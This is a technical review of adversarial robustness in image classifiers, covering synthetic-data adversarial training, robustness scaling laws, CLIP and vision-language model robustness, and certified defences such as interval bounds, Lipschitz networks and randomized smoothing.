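Extra data doesn't help in every theoretical setting. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for Gaussian and binary data, more examples can make robust models fall further behind ordinary ones, at least for a while. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also found that more data can help or hurt. Both papers concern robust models' accuracy on clean data, while Schmidt and colleagues' theorem concerns accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, though, extra images have raised both clean and robust accuracy.

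### What extra images bought on CIFAR-10

WideResNet-70-16 allows a fairly clean comparison because several teams trained it with different extra images. The score for 1 million synthetic images is from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), and the other scores are from RobustBench.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
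|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million synthetic, older diffusion model | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 1 million synthetic, better diffusion model | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 50 million synthetic, better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Real photographs added almost 9 points of robust accuracy, and the best synthetic images added 13.6. For comparison, all the improvements in training methods and settings between 2017 and 2022 added 14 points on WideResNet-34-10.

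The network that reached 70.69% also trained for ten times as long as the one without extra images, at 2,000 passes instead of 200. (A pass here means 50,000 images, however large the collection is.) But extra training is of little use without extra images. When Wang and colleagues doubled the training of a WideResNet-28-10 from 400 to 800 passes on CIFAR-10 alone, its best robust accuracy fell from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million synthetic images added, increasing the training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised the best robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

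They also varied the number of synthetic images while keeping the length of training fixed at 400 passes:

| Synthetic images | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears once the training set reaches about half a million images. Adding more images after that helps much less unless the network is larger or trains for longer.

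Synthetic images help surprisingly much, given that Wang and colleagues' generator learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images and so can't supply any information about the world that those images lack. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also still applies, because it covers every learning algorithm, including one that begins by training a generator. The rise from 57% to 71% therefore suggests that the original images contained much more usable information than earlier methods had extracted. A shortage of real images may still limit robustness on CIFAR-10, but it can't have kept networks at 57%.

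### Why the quality of synthetic images matters

Training on the 50 million images from the newer generator gave robust accuracy 4.6 points higher than training on 100 million from the older one, with the same network and the same number of passes. According to Wang and colleagues, people can't tell the two generators' images apart, but the newer generator has a lower, and so better, FID (1.97 compared with 3.17, when neither generator is given a class label).

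To test how image quality affects robustness, the researchers generated sets of 1 million images with different numbers of generation steps and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on each set. With 5 steps, the FID was 35.54 and robust accuracy was about 57%. With 10 steps, the FID was 2.48 and robust accuracy was 62.81%, and with 20 steps they were 1.82 and 63.35%. Using 40 steps made both slightly worse. The 5-step images still improved robust accuracy compared with using no generated images, but by less than half as much as the better images did.

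A network trained on synthetic images becomes robust around those images. If they differ systematically from real photographs, some of that robustness does not carry over to the photographs. Even differences too small to see could plausibly matter, since adversarial attacks also work through such details. The way the images are labeled also affects robustness. Images from an unconditional generator need a second network to guess their labels, while a generator that draws a requested class produces images whose labels are known in advance. Requesting the class raised robust accuracy from 62.45% to 63.35%.

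Diffusion models may help through their internal representations of images as well as the images they generate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that these representations are partly robust, and that training a classifier to align its own representations with them consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets.

### A scaling law for robustness

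Researchers who train language models use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, to predict how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow. Bartoldson and colleagues did the same for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of seven different qualities. In slightly simplified notation, their main formula is

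$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{q}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{p}.$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters, apart from FID, are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second is the loss from having too few images, and it shrinks as D grows. The third is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images of the given quality.

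Lower image quality therefore makes each additional image less useful and also raises the floor on the loss. The fitted floor is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator with an FID of zero. After 10²⁵ operations of training, thousands of times more than anyone has used on CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61 with the real generator, of which 0.56 is the floor.

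Training a robust image classifier takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in the difference. Most of the rest arises because convolutional networks apply each weight at many positions in an image.

The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between the size of the network and the number of training images. With good images, both should grow at roughly the same rate. With poor images, more of the computation should go into the network, because additional images help less. By this standard, the network behind the 70.69% record was too large for the amount of training it received. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more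 images, and it reached 71.59%.

Their largest run produced the top score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, 73.71%. The network, a WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million synthetic examples drawn from 300 million different images, with one real image mixed in for every seven synthetic ones. Judging by its depth, it has about 365 million weights, so training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is nearly seven times the computation used for the previous WideResNet record, which the new score beat by 3 points.

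### A billion times more computation

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked how far this could go. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with a perfect image generator and unlimited computation. (A small study of people looking at the attacked images gave a similar figure for human accuracy.) They estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Compared with the network that scored 73.71%, this is an increase of

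$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{21}} = 10^{9},$$

or a factor of a billion. Computation would have to double about thirty times to gain the remaining 16 points. On average, each tenfold increase would add 1.8 points, with more of the gain coming early on.

The figure of 10³⁰ is very uncertain. The largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the forecast extrapolates more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the data. It is also very sensitive to the height of the ceiling. If the curve flattens out near 90%, the last point or two takes enormous amounts of computation, but if the ceiling were 93%, reaching 90% would take far less. The estimate of the ceiling is somewhat better supported, because two different formulas gave similar floors for perfect images, at 0.48 and 0.52.

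Both formulas assume that researchers keep training WideResNets using TRADES with ten attack steps. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has already reached 74.97% with only 50 million synthetic images, which suggests that a better architecture can improve robustness at every scale. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the field needs better algorithms and architectures as well as scale, and their forecast is best read as support for that conclusion.

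An earlier study was even more pessimistic about computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying their size, loss, number of attack steps and length of training, and whether they used 1 million synthetic images. For the best network at each level of computation, they fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}.$$

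With an exponent this small, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023. That would raise their best result of 60.14% by 1.4 points, which is close to the average in Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast.

But this law has already failed as a forecast. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-70-16 that reached 59.92% robust accuracy after roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, as estimated by the 7,822 × N × D rule. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run used about 35 times as many operations, which under the law should have raised robust accuracy to about 62%. It reached 73.71%, a gain that under the law would have required roughly a billion times more computation.

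The difference comes mainly from the training images. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that networks trained with synthetic images gained more from extra computation than those trained without them, but they tested only one set of synthetic images, from an older generator.

The 59.92% network in their study was meant to reproduce a published result of 63.58%, and despite careful checking they never found the reason for the difference. This gap of 3.7 points is larger than many of the improvements papers report, so some of the recorded progress may depend on details of the training setup that nobody has identified.

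### Adversarial training on a billion images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, while the web has billions. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues made adversarial training practical at that scale. The network first trains for a long time on shrunken images, such as 112 by 112 pixels, with an attack of one or two steps. It then trains briefly on full-sized images with three attack steps. In a test on ImageNet, shrinking the images in the first stage cut total computation by about three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

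Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption. A separate language network, already trained and kept fixed, turns the captions into numbers. The next table gives results on ImageNet against 20-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size.

| Network | Largest training set | Operations (× 10¹⁹) | Accuracy under attack |
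|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400 million | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation but added only 0.2 points. With ten times as many images, the larger network was 2.2 points better than the smaller one. As on CIFAR-10, a larger network helped little without more data. More varied images also added 1.4 points for ViT-L when the amount of training stayed the same.

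The largest network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, so the attack could make it misclassify about 15% of the images it had classified correctly. It was also much more robust than earlier networks to L2 and L1 attacks, although it had not been trained against them.

This gain of 11.4 points took 12 times as much computation as the earlier network, and it far exceeds the 1.8 points per tenfold increase in the CIFAR-10 forecast. The forecast could still be right, because CIFAR-10 had a similar surge when synthetic images arrived, gaining 13.6 points for ten times as much training, before progress slowed. The same may happen on ImageNet. The perturbation budget on ImageNet is also half as large as on CIFAR-10.

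A shortage of real images in CIFAR-10 can't fully explain the difference either, because the forecast of 10³⁰ operations already assumes an unlimited supply of perfect ones. The ImageNet results suggest that returns to scale needn't be as poor everywhere as they now are on CIFAR-10. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off, but they didn't fit a scaling law, so nobody knows where the ceiling on ImageNet lies.

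### Does ordinary scale bring robustness by itself?

Large models have become much better at many tasks they weren't specifically trained for, so robustness might also emerge with scale. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, is a good test. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, including classes it was never explicitly trained to recognise.

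In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the robustness of CLIP and three adversarially trained versions of it. TeCoA and FARE are versions of the finished CLIP model fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet images. For ΔCLIP, the researchers used adversarial training from the start, on more than a billion web images. The attack budget is 4/255. ObjectNet is a separate test set of everyday objects.

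| Model | Adversarial training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| FARE | Fine-tuning | 70.8% | 35.4% | 9.7% |
| TeCoA | Fine-tuning | 74.9% | 42.5% | 13.1% |
| ΔCLIP | From the start | 74.8% | 60.0% | 42.9% |

CLIP scored 0% under attack on all six test sets. The ViT-L in the previous table, which was adversarially trained on a web dataset the same size as CLIP's, reached 62.2% on ImageNet. The attacks and training details differ, but not enough to explain a gap of that size. Ordinary training rewards a network for classifying typical images correctly, and more data doesn't change that goal.

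Fine-tuning takes much less computing power than training from scratch, but the robustness it adds is mostly confined to images like those in the fine-tuning set. TeCoA keeps 42.5% accuracy on ImageNet and only 13.1% on ObjectNet. ΔCLIP does much better on ObjectNet, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet is close to CLIP's. However, it is less accurate than CLIP on harder clean images, scoring 46.1% against CLIP's 77.5% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers often get wrong.

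A larger but less carefully chosen dataset doesn't seem to help ordinary models much either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture and different training data, and found that more data without quality control helped very little. Many of its tests used milder changes, such as shifts in hue and brightness, so the results provide little evidence about white-box attacks.

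### Vision-language models

Chatbots that accept images usually pass them through a vision encoder, often CLIP, which turns the image into a form that a language model can process. These chatbots also inherit the encoder's weaknesses. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports near-zero performance under attack for LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, with its standard encoder. The tests covered captioning images and answering questions about them, so the results aren't directly comparable with robust accuracy in classification.

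Malik and colleagues replaced the model's encoder with encoders from the billion-image project described above and trained the rest of the model around them. Under strong attacks, accuracy in answering questions about images was on average 11.7% higher than with fine-tuned encoders that had to stay close to the original CLIP. Encoders whose adversarial training used only ImageNet images transferred less well, which suggests that learning from captions matters as well as scale.

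Adversarial training of the whole model works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, performance fell on both clean and attacked images. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it without a robust encoder, their model collapsed completely. With a robust encoder, both groups found that adversarial training improved the model further.

There are no comparable figures for the leading commercial models. A white-box test needs the model's weights, which the companies keep private, so outsiders have to build adversarial images on other models and see whether the images also fool the commercial ones (a transfer attack). *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) notes that Fort and Lakshminarayanan succeeded with this method in 2024 against the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models of the time, and that no solution had yet emerged at scale. Newer models may be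 harder to fool, but a failed transfer attack would be weak evidence of robustness.

Two remedies that require less computation apply only when the model is in use. Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations of the incoming image raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker in this test didn't know about the transformations. Random resizing also looked promising on ImageNet, but attackers later reduced accuracy to zero by averaging over the randomness.

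The other remedy is to let the model do more computation before it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this mostly on smaller vision-language models and found that extra computation that helps on clean images doesn't necessarily help on attacked ones. The paper argues that it can help substantially if training, such as adversarial training, has already taught the model to follow its security instructions on attacked images.

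## How much robustness can be proved?

Nearly all the scores so far come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so certified accuracy is the most reliable measure of progress. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget of 8/255, the highest published certified accuracy appears to be 41.78%, from 2023. This is lower than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores under AutoAttack.

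Robustness is hard to prove because a proof must cover every permitted image. By 2019, no exact method had handled a network with more than about 100,000 internal values. Researchers therefore accept methods that sometimes fail to prove that a safe image is safe, or they build classifiers whose robustness is easy to prove.

### Passing intervals through the layers

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the range of values that each part of the network could take:

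1. Replace each pixel value with the interval the attacker can reach, such as 112 to 128 for a value of 120.
2. For each unit in the next layer, work out the lowest and highest weighted sum that these intervals allow.
3. Apply the activation function to both ends of the result.
4. Repeat up to the last layer, which gives an interval for each class score.
5. Certify the image if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest.

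If the intervals entering a layer have centres μ and half-widths r, the weighted sums with weights W and offsets b have

$$\text{centre} = W\mu + b, \qquad \text{half-width} = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with every weight made positive. This is the worst case for a linear classifier, ε‖w‖₁, applied to one unit at a time.

The intervals are exact for a single unit but loosen over several layers, because the method ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose a value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units copy it, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The next layer starts from this inflated range and usually widens it further, so in a deep network the final intervals overlap and the method cannot prove robustness.

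### Training for verifiability

In practice, a network usually cannot be certified unless it was trained with proofs in mind. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a small seven-layer network that kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A leading verifier, which uses tighter linear bounds and splits the problem into cases, could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

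Certified training addresses this by computing the loss from the worst scores the intervals allow. Training then favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn. Tighter bounds than plain intervals often make training worse, apparently because the loss becomes less smooth and harder to minimise.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combined intervals with tighter linear bounds in a method called CROWN-IBP, which trained networks more reliably than intervals alone did. The version presented at ICLR 2020 reports a certified accuracy of 33.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

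Recent methods mix certified and adversarial training. Melis and colleagues' version, AD-CERT, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

where the first term trains the network to match, on attacked images, the probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives for the clean ones. A small α gives higher clean accuracy, but below a certain point the network becomes almost impossible to certify. The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case. That does no harm, because a separate verifier supplies the proof after training.

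### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another approach limits how fast the class scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the image by a distance δ never moves the scores by more than Lδ. If s₁ is the highest score and s₂ the second highest, the label cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L} \;\;\text{in L2}, \qquad \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2L} \;\;\text{in L∞}.$$

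With L = 1, a lead of 16/255 therefore certifies an image at the L∞ budget of 8/255. The certificate depends only on the scores, so computing it takes a single run of the network.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but in an ordinary network the product is so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of at most 1, and train for a large lead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of network on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, which vanished within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

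The constraint rules out some useful components. Standard attention, the operation transformers use to combine information across an image, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified in this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This largely excludes transformers, which have produced some of the best empirical results.

For L∞, even the usual weighted sums limit the radius a network can certify. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) considered simple rules on d inputs that are each 0 or 1, such as "answer yes if any input is 1". A robust classifier for this rule could tolerate changes of up to 1/2 in every input. But if a weighted sum has an L∞ constant of 1, the sizes of its weights add up to at most 1, so if it treats all inputs alike, changing one input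 from 0 to 1 changes the sum by at most 1/d. They proved that, for any such rule that depends only on how many inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d).

Taking the maximum of the inputs avoids the problem, because changing one input by one unit can change the maximum by one unit, yet the function's L∞ Lipschitz constant is still 1. SortNet, a network by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, sorts each unit's inputs by size before weighting them, so it can represent maxima and other ranked values. It certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with just six fully connected layers.

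In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues then trained SortNet on synthetic images from the generator that Wang and colleagues had used for adversarial training. The table compares their result with those of other methods at 8/255. CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), and AD-CERT are the latest interval-based methods.

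| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, later re-tuned | 2018 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| SortNet with 10 million synthetic images | 2023 | 54.75% | 41.78% |
| CC-DIST | 2026 | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% |

By 2023, researchers had raised certified accuracy 8.7 points above the CROWN-IBP model's, mainly by changing the network. Interval-based training has barely improved, because the best 2026 method is only 0.56 points ahead of a well-tuned version of the 2018 method.

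Synthetic data also helped less than in adversarial training. Without dropout, a regularisation method, SortNet reached 41.76% with 1 million synthetic images and 41.78% with 10 million. A tightly constrained network may be unable to use more data.

A certificate remains valid however strong later attacks become, but it can be wrong if the program that computed it has a bug. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable faults in the certifier for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. One common risk is that the procedure for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant, which approaches the true value from below, stops too early. The estimate is then too small and the certified radius too large.

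### Randomized smoothing

Interval and Lipschitz methods restrict the network. Randomized smoothing instead works with any classifier, by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.
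2. To classify a new image, make many copies with fresh noise, run the base classifier on each, and return the most common label.
3. To certify the image, run a much larger number of copies, typically 100,000. From the counts, compute a cautious lower bound p_A on the probability of the most common label and an upper bound p_B on that of any other.
4. The vote then cannot change within the L2 radius

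$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0 and 90% into 1.28.

The formula is a Lipschitz certificate. However irregular the base classifier is, smoothing it with Gaussian noise ensures that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. An attack of size δ can therefore lower this value by at most δ/σ for the top class and raise it by at most δ/σ for the runner-up, so the prediction cannot change while δ is less than R.

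Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64 .$$

No change with an L2 norm below 0.64 can alter the label, and this radius is larger than the standard L2 budget of 0.5. The certificate is statistical because it depends on a random sample of noise. With Cohen and colleagues' settings, the chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

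### Why smoothing weakens for L∞ in high dimension

An L2 guarantee covers a ball around the image, while an L∞ budget is a cube. If the cube extends a distance ε along each of d dimensions, its corners are ε√d from the centre. It fits inside the ball only if ε is at most R/√d. For the example on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, this gives

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.0116 \approx \frac{3}{255}.$$

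So a guarantee that exceeds the standard L2 budget covers less than half of the standard L∞ budget. To cover the full 8/255, R would have to be 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier would need to give the same label to about 99.97% of noisy copies. If it did so for only 90%, σ would have to be 1.36, which is more than the whole brightness range and would hide most of the picture.

A better conversion would not help, at least for Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that R is the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. For any change larger than R, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose vote changes. Any larger cube has corners outside the ball, so the proof cannot cover it.

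Other kinds of noise have the same problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite several theoretical results showing that smoothing cannot give useful L∞ guarantees beyond a radius of order 1/√d. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting the L2 guarantee from Gaussian noise can by itself achieve state-of-the-art certified L∞ robustness.

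The barrier is less severe when the extra dimensions come only from higher resolution. Enlarging a picture spreads the same content over more pixels, so a classifier can average out more noise. If σ can double when the width and height double, then R and √d both double and the L∞ guarantee stays the same. Even so, ImageNet pictures have 150,528 values at the usual size, so an L2 radius of 3 guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 2/255, half the standard budget.

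Smoothing remains competitive at small L∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers every L∞ change up to 2.3/255, and the best smoothed classifier in the next table certifies 65.5% of images at that radius. AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at 2/255. The smoothed classifier also has higher clean accuracy (91.2% against 79.21%), but it was trained on much more data.

### Diffusion denoisers and the L2 records

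Early results were limited because the base classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. Diffusion models are trained to remove this kind of noise, so neither network needed retraining, although fine-tuning the classifier helped on CIFAR-10. A single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence, probably because each extra step adds noise and destroys some information about the original.

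The table shows certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Smoothing method | Year | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, with an earlier and looser proof | 2019 | 2.0% (44.0%) | 16.0% (33.0%) |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 43.0% (75.0%) | 49.0% (67.0%) |
| With adversarial training | 2019 | 57.6% (75.6%) | 56.0% (65.0%) |
| Boosting | 2022 | 60.4% (76.8%) | 57.0% (65.6%) |
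| With a diffusion denoiser | 2022 | 65.5% (91.2%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |

The denoiser raised the ImageNet record by 14 points. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller than it looks, because adversarial training with extra data had already reached 63.4%, and Carlini and colleagues' classifier had also learned from photographs outside CIFAR-10. The benefit disappears at large radii. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, the denoiser method certifies 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

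Diffusion purification, the defence that failed when attackers computed its gradients correctly, also adds noise to an image and then removes it with a denoiser. The same attack can't break smoothing's guarantee, because that guarantee comes from the vote over many noisy copies and holds whatever the denoiser does.

Later work has tried to reduce the method's tradeoffs. A single noise level works well for either small or large radii, but not both, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies it from image to image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (May 2026) reports that its method ran 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines, but that diffusion-based methods still had the highest certified accuracy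 on ImageNet in its comparison.

Lipschitz networks have recently improved faster. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions with shifts of the image and used an update rule that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they preserve distances. These changes let them train networks with up to 2 billion weights. Their best CIFAR-10 network has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.7% of images at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Altstidl and colleagues' best network in 2023 had 81.42% clean accuracy and certified 69.05% of images at the same radius. Both networks used synthetic images.

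But a radius of 0.14 is less than a third of the standard L2 budget, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls to 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, its certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for earlier Lipschitz networks and 54.3% for smoothing with a diffusion denoiser.

### Certified and empirical accuracy compared

The next table sets the highest certified figures above against RobustBench's records for accuracy under attack.

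| Dataset and budget | Under attack | Certified | Clean accuracy of the certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 41.78% | 54.75% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 17.28% | 27.58% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 65.5% | 91.2% |

The two accuracy figures in each row come from different networks, so the 32-point gap in the first row does not measure how much real robustness proofs miss. On networks trained for certification, proofs miss very little. AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a point.

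Most of the gap probably comes from the constraints that make a network's robustness provable. AD-CERT's teacher and student have the same architecture, but the student's clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 5 points lower. The difference in clean accuracy is larger between the best networks of each kind. The best certified L∞ classifier mislabels 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the network with the highest accuracy under attack mislabels 6%.

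A certificate for one perturbation budget is also weak evidence of robustness under another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a Lipschitz network that certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 36/255. The network's accuracy is only 21.0% under an L∞ attack of 8/255.

Smoothing loses less clean accuracy but needs far more computation. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet one. Carlini and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on a data-centre chip, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes two weeks. Classifying without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds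 but gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies cut this to 1%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make certification fast enough for small devices and reports running its method on a Raspberry Pi. Lipschitz networks do not need this speedup because a single run gives both the label and the certificate.

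## Does robustness have to cost accuracy, or is it out of reach in principle?

The robust networks described so far all mislabel more unaltered photographs than the best ordinary networks do, so present methods do reduce accuracy. Some theorists have argued that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and others that robustness itself is impossible for high-dimensional images. But each impossibility theorem depends on at least one assumption that nobody has shown to hold for photographs.

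### What robust networks lose on clean images

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate an ordinary network of the same design would be. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows how much lower their clean accuracy was on average, in percentage points. The last column excludes networks that could be compared only with an ordinary network of a similar design, rather than the same one.

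| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind a matched design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The matched comparison comes closest to isolating how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, but it is approximate. Of the 184 networks with a match, 94 have only a proxy. For example, nobody has published the ordinary accuracy of WideResNet-70-16, so the comparison uses the smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%, instead. On CIFAR-100, only 10 of the 38 networks have an exact match.

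The matched figures may understate how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the L∞ category were trained with extra data, while the ordinary WideResNets were not. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracies come from an older training recipe, and better recipes exist.

But the averages include many old networks, and the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk. The mean clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 L∞ entries rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 93.16% in 2023. Synthetic images raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 by 8 points and its robust accuracy by 13.6. The two could not have risen together if the earlier networks had already been at the limit of a strict trade-off.

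### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which the trade-off is unavoidable. A coin flip sets the label y to +1 or −1. The classifier then sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{3}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

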